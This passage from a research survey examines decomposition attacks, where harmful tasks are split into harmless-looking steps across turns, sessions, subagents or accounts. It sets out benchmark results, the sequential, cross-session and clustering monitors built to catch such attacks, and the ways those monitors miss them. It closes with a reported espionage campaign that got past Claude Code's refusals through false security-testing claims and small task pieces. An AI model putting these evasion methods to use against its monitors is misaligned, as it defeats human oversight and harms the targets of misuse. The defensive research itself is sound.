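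Their larger follow-up, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026), introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version divided into steps. The divided versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average, even though the steps shared one context. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches models to check the latest prompt for harm, but not to consider what a series of prompts is leading to.

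GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and it had let through half of the 50 tasks even when they were given whole. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on two harmful tasks. They sent the parts of each task either all in one prompt or one at a time in a single conversation. The average success rate was 18.7% when the parts were sent together and 26% when they were sent one at a time. Dividing the task hardly helped against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

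The models received the same list of parts in both cases, so this difference measures only the effect of spreading the parts over several turns, which is modest. Isak and Dressman counted an attack as a success if it produced half the items on a checklist, so some successes would not have given the attacker a finished product. The success rate rose further when each part went to a new session, where the model had no record of the other parts.

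### Tasks designed to be divided

DecomposedHarm's agent tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark whose tasks weren't designed to be split into steps. When researchers split an existing task, a step may still reveal the harmful aim, or the steps may follow an order that no real attacker would choose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tries to avoid these problems with DecompBench, a set of 253 tasks designed to be split.

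The researchers began with a simulated workplace that runs real software, including a database and a code-hosting platform, and listed 335 ordinary operations an agent could perform there. They wrote 101 attack outlines by hand. Each outline is a graph in which an arrow between two steps means the later step needs the earlier one's output. A program filled the outlines with suitable operations, a language model rejected implausible combinations, and the researchers checked the finished tasks.

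Every task is meant to satisfy four conditions:

1. The whole task is harmful.
2. No single operation completes it.
3. Each step is harmless when seen alone.
4. A weak model without safeguards can't complete the whole task.

If the last condition did not hold, an attacker would have no reason to use a guarded model. To test the condition, the researchers gave the tasks, unsplit, to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. The model did not refuse any of the 253 tasks, but it also failed to complete any.

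GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine steps, with an average of six. Three guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe) assessed each step alone and rated about 97% of the steps harmless. At that rate, each guard could have flagged steps in at most about a fifth of the tasks.

Six of the seven agents tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split into steps, these agents refused at least one step in 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks but 43% to 68% of the split ones. The seventh agent, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused much less often whether the tasks were whole or split.

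Most failures on divided tasks were ordinary mistakes, and at most a third were refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attribute to overthinking rather than caution.

These results show that recent models can refuse whole tasks often but refuse the parts of those tasks much less often. They don't show what happens in one continuous conversation, because the researchers cleared the agent's history after every step. The agent could learn about earlier steps only from the files and records it had changed. Isak and Dressman found a much smaller effect when the conversation continued, although they used different tasks and models. Running DecompBench without clearing the history would show how much of the drop in refusals comes from the missing context.

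### A monitor that rereads the run

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding a sequential monitor. This is the simplest form of stateful monitor, a second language model instructed to look for a harmful goal behind a series of requests.

Each time the user sends a request, the monitor judges it together with all the earlier ones, and it stops the run once they seem to add up to something harmful. A request that looked innocent at step two can therefore contribute to a decision to stop the run at step seven.

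Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues call guarding against this kind of attack "surprisingly easy". With a carefully written prompt, a small monitor achieved a 93% defence rate, doing better than Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. They report that it also remained effective when they mixed in many random tasks and searched automatically for ways around it.

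Their own 2025 study had found much worse results. The best monitors judged intentions correctly 86% of the time, and adding unrelated harmless steps sharply reduced their accuracy. Basic prompt changes, combining several monitors and using a more capable model didn't reliably help.

Much of the later success seems to come from the prompt. Developers can change a prompt easily, but one tuned on a single collection of tasks may fit that collection better than real attacks. The result is also hard to apply without knowing how many harmless runs the monitor would stop.

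### False positives and timing

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested sequential monitors on DecomposedHarm's agent tasks and measured false positives. The original dataset contains only the user's requests, so they used Gemma 4, an open model, to write the rest of each run, including the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. This produced 582 harmful runs and 583 harmless ones. They also made a version of each harmful run with harmless steps mixed in.

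Each monitor scored suspicion from 1 to 10. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and the threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| Monitor | What it judges | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag within the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's latest message, alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Sequential | The whole run so far, for its overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
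| Action-focused sequential | The agent's current action, given the whole run so far | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | Passages that a first model quotes from the run | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The sequential monitor missed fewer than one in twenty harmful runs, so the 2026 result holds up well in this test. Reading the whole run clearly helped, but the single-message monitor still flagged 78.4% of harmful runs, which suggests that many of the agent's actions looked suspicious even without their history. Dividing the tasks more carefully might leave less for a monitor to find.

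A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for automatic blocking. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, the sequential monitor would raise about 104 false alarms for every true one. The rate is more reasonable for a first filter, since Anthropic's two-stage cascade also sent about 10% of traffic to its second classifier. Raising the threshold wouldn't necessarily reduce the rate. When a monitor gives many harmless runs the highest possible score, no threshold separates them from harmful ones. On prompt injection, the sequential monitor gave 63% of harmless runs the highest score, so it couldn't flag anything without flagging them too.

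The table's last column concerns timing. In one simulated run of 72 messages, the agent drafted a phishing email at message 14, committed to sending it at message 25, and sent stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues define the harm window $W$ as the stretch from the first harmful commitment to the action that achieves the goal, here messages 25 to 68. If $t^*$ is the message at which the monitor first raises a flag, the aim is to

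$$\text{maximise } P(t^* \in W \mid \text{harmful run}) \quad \text{while} \quad P(\text{any flag} \mid \text{harmless run}) \le 0.1$$

The sequential monitor raised its first flag within the window in only 16.6% of harmful runs. Nearly all its other first flags came too early, many by a single message, because the monitor flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. After allowing for this, the sequential monitor did about as well as the action-focused one.

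These scores overstate the problem of early flags for misuse, because stopping a harmful run early still prevents the harm. However, many of the early flags came on preparatory steps that honest users may also take, so those users could be flagged too. The benchmark's harmless runs partly test for this, because they often start with the same research step as a harmful run.

Pramod and colleagues also copied the harmful runs and changed each copy so that the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm. With most of the models they tested, action-focused monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But a developer looking for malicious accounts might want to know about a refused request, while one deciding whether to block an action wouldn't need the flag. The two uses require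 different thresholds, and perhaps different monitors.

The action-focused monitor also does better on runs with prompt injection, where the user is innocent. It reached an AUC of 0.985 on these runs, while the ordinary sequential monitor was close to guessing at 0.52. Focusing on actions lowered AUC by less than 0.01 on divided tasks. A developer who wants one monitor for both problems therefore has good reason to have it judge what the agent does.

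All of these runs are simulations, and Gemma 4 had access to the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's part. It sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for the final step, which could make a run easier to recognise as harmful. This can't fully explain the good results, because monitors that used two of Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' original prompts, and were given only the user's messages and the tool results, flagged 94% to 95% of harmful runs.

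The thresholds are also somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose them on the same harmless runs they used for scoring. When they set the thresholds on separate runs, the share of first flags within the harm window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. They caution that the benchmark does not measure how well the monitor works against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Guard models on recorded runs

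Many developers would rather use an existing guard model than write their own monitor. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 7 specialised guards and 13 general-purpose models on more than 1,000 recorded agent runs.

They started from runs in which an agent had completed a harmless task correctly. A program checked where a particular fault could plausibly occur, inserted it and cut the run off there, so the guard had to judge the faulty step before it took effect. This gives each fault's exact location without relying on a model's judgment. *ATBench* (2026), another benchmark of recorded runs, gives only one verdict for each complete run, so it can't show whether a guard would have acted in time.

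When the models had to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", the specialised and general models made opposite mistakes, and neither kind would be much use in a product. The open guards based on Llama and Granite flagged fewer than 20% of unsafe runs and fewer than 3% of harmless ones. GPT-5 mini caught most unsafe runs but also flagged 83% of harmless ones.

Some models did much better when asked for a more specific answer. Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged 90% of harmless runs when it received a list of risks and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". When it instead had to choose between "harmless" and four kinds of risk, it wrongly flagged 16% and identified 83% of the unsafe runs. Other Qwen3 models also improved, but several models outside that family did worse, presumably in part because they now had to name the right kind of risk.

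A model's score on TraceSafe correlated strongly with its ability to interpret structured data (about 0.8) and fairly strongly with its programming ability (0.63). The score barely correlated with resistance to jailbreaks (0.05). Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that guards struggle mainly because tool records are full of nested data and technical descriptions. A guard that does well on chat may therefore need training on tool records before it can follow an agent run.

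The benchmark is less informative about malicious users. Its 12 risks include injected instructions, leaked passwords, invented tools and missing units in a tool's description, but not a user who splits a harmful task into steps. Some of these risks are also far from what a content classifier is meant to catch. Llama Guard flagged every leak of a user's personal information but only 2.4% of the instructions planted in tool results. Llama Guard's poor overall score reflects both the narrow range of problems it covers and its difficulty with tool records.

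### Reading the guard's internal states

A guard may pick up information from a run that it doesn't use in its verdict. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested this with pairs of nearly identical runs. In one set, only one run of each pair contained openly harmful content. In the other set, both runs had the same messages and actions, but one run's tool description lacked information the agent needed to use the tool safely.

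When one run in a pair contained harmful content, three open guards ranked it as more dangerous over 70% of the time. On pairs with different tool descriptions, they did no better than guessing. Yet a simple measure of the guards' internal activations ranked up to 94% of those pairs correctly. This signal was strongest in the middle layers of the network and weaker near the end, where a guard produces its verdict.

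Jiao and Anderson also found that the activation patterns for harmful content and for unsafe tool use were almost unrelated, with their directions nearly at right angles. A guard that detects one problem well may therefore be poor at detecting the other.

They used these findings to build TACIT, which passes a complete run through an ordinary language model and applies a linear probe to the model's activations. This model doesn't have to be the agent, and it doesn't generate a written verdict. TACIT took 40 milliseconds per run, compared with 53 for AgentDoG, a guard trained on agent runs, and 215 for Qwen3Guard, a content guard.

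Jiao and Anderson scored the systems on six benchmarks, including TraceSafe and ATBench. The table gives macro-F1, which combines the share of safe or unsafe runs a system finds with how often it is right when it applies that label, and weights the two kinds equally. In the right-hand column, TACIT had no training data from the benchmark being scored. Both columns use the released versions of the guards.

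| System | New runs from benchmarks used to train TACIT | Benchmarks left out of TACIT's training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, single probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers combined | 86.2 | 65.7 |

TACIT's lead over AgentDoG shrank from 24 points to under 5 on a benchmark that was new to TACIT. Much of TACIT's apparent skill therefore depends on having been trained on similar runs labelled under the same rules. The comparison slightly favours AgentDoG, whose training data was produced the same way as ATBench, but that can't explain the 20-point drop in TACIT's score. Developers should expect a similar drop when real attackers behave differently from those in the training data.

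It is also unclear how well TACIT would detect divided tasks. Each step is designed to contain nothing openly harmful. Jiao and Anderson define unsafe tool use as an action that doesn't fit the tool, the user's authorisation or the source of the instruction. A divided task may not meet this definition, because a malicious user authorises every step and the agent may use every tool correctly. A probe could still learn to recognise harmful combinations of steps, but it would need training examples of them.

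### Runs of several hundred steps

A sequential monitor becomes expensive in a long run because it keeps rereading the same text. If it reads everything so far after each of $N$ messages, the total number of messages it reads is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + N = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

A monitor that rereads the whole run after every message reads a total of 465 messages for a 30-message run, about the average length of Pramod and colleagues' harmful runs. For a 400-message run, the total is 80,200, about 200 times the number of messages in the run. Monitoring only the agent's messages reduces the computation. Checking less often does too, but an action may then take effect before the next check. A small monitor needs less computation for each reading, and in Pramod and colleagues' tests, even a model with 2 billion parameters had an AUC of at least 0.90 on divided tasks.

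There is little evidence about accuracy at that length. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that guards' accuracy stayed steady in runs of up to about 22,000 characters, but that is only around 5,000 tokens. Accuracy was higher in runs with at least 15 steps than in runs with five, perhaps because descriptions of the available tools take up much of a short record. Pramod and colleagues' harmful runs were also short, averaging 42 messages even with harmless steps mixed in.

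Showing a monitor more of the history may not be enough to catch a task split into steps. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which a misaligned agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more of the history missed it, while a monitor that tracked accumulating suspicious signs caught it. A malicious user who splits up a task poses a similar problem, but the experiment didn't test that case.

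### Actions missing from the record

Some of an agent's actions may never reach a monitor. In *guardscope*, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer. They worked out which of these routes a control would check if it were placed at each of several positions, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, the agent's own permission system, or the operating system's kernel.

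The simplest gateway always checks only one of the 15 routes, and the agent's permission system checks five. Five routes bypass every control outside the kernel, including a program that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended. A kernel control could in principle check at least 13 routes, but it records only low-level events, such as the opening of a file, and not which tool or session caused them. This makes it hard for a monitor to infer what the user wants from those records.

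Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis by replaying 15 fixed actions under real controls. A gateway combined with the agent's permission system checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and contacting the network directly, took effect without a check. ActPlane, a kernel control, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls.

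Together, these controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. But one log would contain tool names and arguments and the other files and processes, so someone would still have to match the entries before a sequential monitor could evaluate the whole run.

The replayed actions used only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the rest come from analysis alone. Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked if it passes through a control, whether or not the control judges it correctly, so their coverage figures are an upper limit on what the controls would catch.

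## Tasks spread over subagents, sessions and accounts

A sequential monitor can combine evidence only from the steps it receives. If an agent hands parts of a task to subagents, or a user spreads the parts over several sessions or accounts, each record contains only a fragment of the task. A monitor could check every message and tool call in one record and still find nothing to flag.

### When no context holds the whole task

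Subagents pose the mildest version of this problem, because the harness that starts them can link them to the same run. The main agent normally has the user's whole request, so it can still refuse. How often it does may depend on how finely it divides the work. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied a computer-use system in which GPT-5 planned the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated the screen. Of 80 tasks that had ended badly in at least one earlier run, GPT-5 blocked 15 when it delegated large pieces of work but only 5 when it delegated small ones, such as typing a username. Delegating large pieces required a fuller plan, which made the danger easier to notice. The users in these tasks meant no harm, so the figures may not apply to openly malicious requests.

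A subagent may also be a cheaper model than the one the user chose. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on records that an attacker had tampered with. When the products passed the records to the cheaper subagents they start by default, Claude Code failed in 75 of 180 runs under one form of the attack, and Codex in 44 of 180 under another. Subagents as strong as the main model didn't raise the failure rate, so delegation alone doesn't seem to be the cause. The attack targets the user, so the test doesn't show whether the cheaper models would also refuse a malicious user less often.

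Separate sessions are harder to guard. Isak and Dressman's average success rate rose from 18.7% to 26% when they spread the parts of a task over one conversation, and to 37.4% when they sent each part to a new session. Losing the context therefore helped the attacker somewhat more than spreading the parts over several turns did. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the sessions were separate.

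The nine models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a phishing page or email, and in the other task, which concerned an improvised weapon, it produced none of the items on the checklist. Isak and Dressman used only two tasks, which are too few to rank models. They also accessed the models through GitHub Copilot, whose own safeguards may have contributed to the results.

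### Whether the guarded model adds anything

An attacker gains little by splitting a task if an unguarded model could have done all of it. Brown and colleagues created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a method for generating test questions, to measure this gain because existing tests were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, so an attacker had almost no refusals to get around. HarmBench, another common test, contains requests that models refuse, but with a simple jailbreak most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks, which leaves little for a strong model to add.

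The new questions therefore had to be ones that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. The researchers kept a question only if three capable models agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused it, and weak models answered it wrongly in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions and 15 cybersecurity questions. No expert verified the agreed answers, so some may be wrong, but models' scores on the biology questions closely tracked their scores on other hard biology tests.

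GPT-5 refused nearly all the biology questions when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks got correct answers to 18.7% of them, while the best version of the decomposition attack got correct answers to 50.6%. Decomposition had no such advantage against less guarded models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it reached 65.6% and the best jailbreak reached 67.3%.

These are multiple-choice questions, so even guesses score points. A small open model that split the questions and answered the parts itself got about 30% right, so GPT-5's answers added about 20 percentage points. They added less for attackers with better models of their own. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without it. Gemini 2.5's answers still added 12 points for Qwen3-235B, so a guarded model can still be useful to an attacker who has a strong open one. But the small model's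 large gain is weak evidence of how much a well-equipped attacker would gain in late 2026.

### Following one user across sessions

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could distinguish sub-questions of the refused questions from sub-questions of ordinary WMDP questions, which cover similar subjects. Llama Guard 3 did only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

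The proposed defence judges each user by their prompts from all sessions together. It scores every prompt and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious ones in a buffer. With each new prompt, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is assembling something harmful. If it decides they are, the service refuses all their later requests. A simpler monitor that kept only the latest prompts failed when harmless prompts pushed the harmful ones out. The buffer keeps harmful prompts as long as they score higher than most of the user's other prompts.

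The benefit depended on the model reading the buffer. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small Llama Guard but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, presumably because the larger model was better at connecting the prompts. The buffer also kept flags much more accurate when harmful prompts were rare. At settings that caught 90% of harmful cases, the share of flags that were correct fell from 16% when one prompt in ten was harmful to 0.3% when one in 1,000 was, if prompts were judged one at a time. With the buffer, it fell only from 19% to 14%. More than four in five flags were still wrong, which makes it hard to justify refusing everything a flagged user asks afterwards.

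#### Reading everything or reading a selection

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge sessions. The first gave the model everything from all the sessions in one long context. The second had it judge each session alone. The third selected up to 50 messages that stood out from the rest and had the model judge those together.

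The benchmark has 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, each spread over many sessions. Half of the harmless scenarios imitate the pattern of an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. Azarafrooz also made a second version of the attacks, in which another model reworded the sessions that looked suspicious when read alone.

| What the model read | Original attacks found | Reworded attacks found | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work that resembled an attack |
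|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions together | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Reading the full record caused fewer false alarms than reading one session at a time, but it found slightly fewer attacks. The longest record filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so all the text fit. In 12 of the reworded attacks no single session looked suspicious, and the model with the full record found 5 of those. But it missed 6 attacks in which at least one session looked suspicious when read alone, apparently because so much harmless text surrounded it. All three methods missed the same 5 attacks.

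The advantage of selecting messages is uncertain because, with only 14 scenarios, a difference as large as 3 false alarms versus 7 would arise by chance about one time in four. Azarafrooz advises treating every figure as directional. Many of the attacks also come from outsiders trying to manipulate a company's agent, which is a different problem from users misusing one. Still, the monitor missed attacks when it had the full record, which fits Hills and colleagues' finding that showing a monitor more history may not be enough.

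#### Counting what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, doesn't rank prompts by suspicion. They argue that the important piece of a divided task may look harmless until the user has the others, so a monitor that discards pieces with low suspicion scores may discard that one. They also distrust users' stated aims, since anyone can invent a good reason.

Magnet uses a list, written by experts, of the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session $j$, a language model reads only what the assistant produced and marks the set of components $v_j$ that it contains. The user's inventory is the union of these sets,

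$$V = \bigcup_j v_j$$

and Magnet flags the user when, for any attack $a$ with required components $R_a$,

$$\frac{|V \cap R_a|}{|R_a|} \ge \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold the developer chooses. If an attack requires five components and $\theta$ is 0.6, the third component triggers a flag. Repeated or unrelated sessions leave the inventory unchanged, so an attacker can't push anything out of it. The flag also comes with an explanation, since it names the components the user has obtained.

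Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, with real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks as the harmless cases. A detector that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that read the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. About 95% of each detector's flags were correct. Linking the sessions clearly helped, but Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector is tiny, about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. Stronger evidence for Magnet comes from a test that flooded the history with repeated material. In the most extreme case, Magnet caught 66% of attacks and the 20-message detector caught 43%.

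The list limits what Magnet can find, because it detects only attacks that an expert has already broken down. And since the inventory never shrinks, long-standing users may fill it by accident. Suppose an attack has $m$ components, and in each session an innocent user has an independent chance $p$ of obtaining any one of them. After $n$ sessions, the chance that the user has them all is

$$\left(1 - (1-p)^n\right)^m$$

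If each of five components independently has a 2% chance of appearing in any session, the chance that an innocent user's history contains all five is about 0.02% after 10 sessions but 49% after 100. A web developer who builds login pages and writes account emails might accumulate them through ordinary work. The real chances are unknown, and a careful list of components could distinguish a login page from one designed to steal passwords. Letting old components expire would make the developer less likely to be flagged, but a patient attacker could then avoid detection by spreading the task over a longer period.

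### Linking accounts without knowing who owns them

Tracking activity by user fails if the attacker opens more accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* tries to link accounts by how similar their requests are.

The researchers first tested how well distributed attacks evade a standard monitor, which reads one context at a time. They used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, was given the subagents' work but not the instructions from the model directing them. At modest false positive rates, it caught nearly every attack that split a task within one context, but only 20% of the distributed ones. It typically caught the single-context attacks while they were still gaining access, but a distributed attack could nearly complete the break-in before being detected.

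The attack also helped a weak model. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but about 37% when it directed GPT-5.2 subagents that didn't know the overall goal. GLM-5, a stronger model, solved 90% with or without the subagents, so an attacker who already had it would have gained nothing, as in the biology questions.

#### How the monitor works

The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

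1. A standard monitor reads the request and its context and gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts the context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar transcripts from any account. It adds the transcript to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
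4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious transcripts, without duplicates. The system escalates the request if its own score is high or if the cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions.
5. On escalation, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious transcripts and allows or refuses the request.

In the third step, if $e_t$ is the new embedding and $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, the closest cluster is

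$$j^* = \arg\max_j\ \langle e_t, c_j\rangle$$

The system makes one comparison per cluster instead of one per transcript. Regrouping all the transcripts after every request would take far too much computation for live traffic, because the work grows with the square of the number of transcripts.

The fourth step combines weak signals. The system adds up the $k$ highest suspicion scores in the cluster and escalates if

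$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)} > \theta$$

provided enough of the transcripts are suspicious individually. For example, five transcripts that each score 0.4 would pass a threshold of 1.8, although a standard monitor might ignore every one of them. Few requests reach the language model, so about 99% of traffic takes hardly longer than it would with the standard monitor. The cost falls on the remaining 1%.

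#### Results in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, the researchers hid distributed attacks among harmless records of coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of the harmful requests in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
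| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better at every comparable setting. When both monitors caught 85% of attacks in the larger stream, the stateful one refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard one. The standard monitor also did much better here than the earlier 20% suggests, so that figure shouldn't be taken as typical of distributed attacks. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, and the gap might have been different with a stronger model.

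The stateful monitor also stopped attacks about 30% earlier. In the larger stream, detection time fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. The researchers scored a missed attack as detected at its end, so part of this gain comes from catching attacks that the standard monitor missed.

They report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. We can't tell from the table by how much, because the false positive rates differ between the two streams. Even the larger stream had only 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a real service would have far more. The false positive rates are also high. In a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means about 400 refusals, and 4.30% means about 1,170. Anthropic's final classifier system refused 0.05% of production queries. That figure counts queries, not conversations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the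 stateful monitor is better suited to selecting cases for review than to refusing requests automatically.

#### Attackers who could see inside it

Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the design for two months, with access to suspicion scores and cluster assignments. They made more than 100,000 attempts and found two main problems. Related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed escalation, and ambiguous transcripts could stay in a cluster long enough to cause many false positives. The final design compares each request with several related clusters and ranks their evidence by suspicion.

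The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers often try variations of the same prompt, and the variations cluster even when they come from different user names. As related evidence accumulated across sessions, the monitor flagged more requests, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens. This supports UK AISI's advice to look for patterns across many interactions. But six people attacking the same exercises may resemble one another more than unconnected attackers would, so real jailbreakers could be harder to group. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still complete parts of a task.

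### What has to connect the pieces

All these methods need something that connects one piece of a task to the next.

| Method | What connects the pieces | What it keeps | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' buffer | A lasting user identity | The user's most suspicious prompts | The attacker changes accounts, or every piece looks ordinary |
| Azarafrooz's selection | A shared stream, such as all traffic to one company's agent | Up to 50 messages that stand out | The revealing messages don't stand out |
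| Magnet | A lasting user identity | Components the user has obtained | The attacker changes accounts, or the attack isn't on the list |
| Stateful online monitor | Similarity between transcripts | Suspicious transcripts in each cluster | The pieces have little in common |

Magnet can connect pieces that look nothing alike, such as a web page and an email, provided one user obtains them, while the online monitor can connect pieces from different accounts if they look alike. Neither is designed for pieces that look different and come from different accounts. Sun and colleagues' proof applies most directly to that case, because the requests may contain nothing that distinguishes one attacker from several strangers.

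A service could run both methods and also make accounts harder to replace. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details or devices, and Brown and colleagues note that opening and switching between many accounts may itself look unusual. It is unclear how much of this products do. *The Violation State* (2026), an outside test, triggered copyright refusals in 30 ChatGPT sessions and saw no warnings or added scrutiny in later ones. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't track violations across sessions, since it could record them without showing it and might treat copyright requests more leniently than requests about weapons.

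### What simulated traffic leaves out

Researchers who create their own traffic know which conversations belong to an attack, while operators of real services rarely do. But the researchers must decide what attacks and ordinary use look like. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmarks probably overstate safety, because real attackers can invent methods that no fixed set of tests includes. The distributed attacks used to evaluate the online monitor all came from one system, so their pieces might resemble one another more than pieces written by several people over several months.

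The harmless traffic matters just as much. In the online monitor's evaluation, it came largely from benchmarks of ordinary software and web tasks. Many of those records resemble one another, but few look suspicious. The traffic lacks groups of people whose work is both similar and slightly suspicious. For example, thirty students on a security course might attempt the same capture-the-flag exercise in the same week, from thirty accounts. A company's security staff might follow the same checklist, or hundreds of researchers might examine a newly announced vulnerability.

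Students working on the same exercise could look very much like a distributed attack. The instructions for the online monitor's language model tell it to treat agreement between sessions as strong evidence of misuse. But if a teacher set the exercise for everyone, thirty similar transcripts are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty. They suggest that the accounts have a common cause, which could be an attacker or a class assignment. The instructions do tell the model not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or capture-the-flag exercises. They also warn that the policy "can over-block legitimate defensive cybersecurity work".

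The danger depends on how common such groups are. Suppose that for every distributed attack there are 50 harmless groups doing similar work, and that the monitor flags 85% of the attacks and 10% of the groups. The chance that a flagged cluster is an attack is then

$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 50 \times 0.10} \approx 15\%$$

About six in seven flags would be for innocent groups. The 10% may be too low, since the methods in Azarafrooz's benchmark wrongly flagged between 21% and 64% of harmless scenarios that resembled attacks. Those scenarios are artificial too, and only a service's own records could show how often real users form such groups.

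An average false positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Most users would rarely notice a monitor that refused 1.47% of harmless conversations at random, but security students and their teachers might find the service unusable if all those refusals fell on them. The harm also depends on how much is refused after a false positive. The online monitor refuses one request at a time, so a student could continue with other work, but Brown and colleagues' defence would refuse everything the student asked from then on.

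## Recorded misuse of deployed agents

AI developers' threat reports describe some real attackers, who make their own choices, unlike the attackers in simulated traffic. One widely discussed case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November.

### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them.

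People in the group chose the targets. Software the group had built then gave tasks to instances of Claude, which mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source security programs. In one published example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, breaking in and exploring the network. The person who reviewed its findings and approved the break-in, which took two to ten minutes, was one of the attackers, so the approval did not act as a safeguard.

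Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

The group got past Claude's refusal training in two ways. Its operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. They also had the work split into small technical tasks that security staff do routinely, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation.

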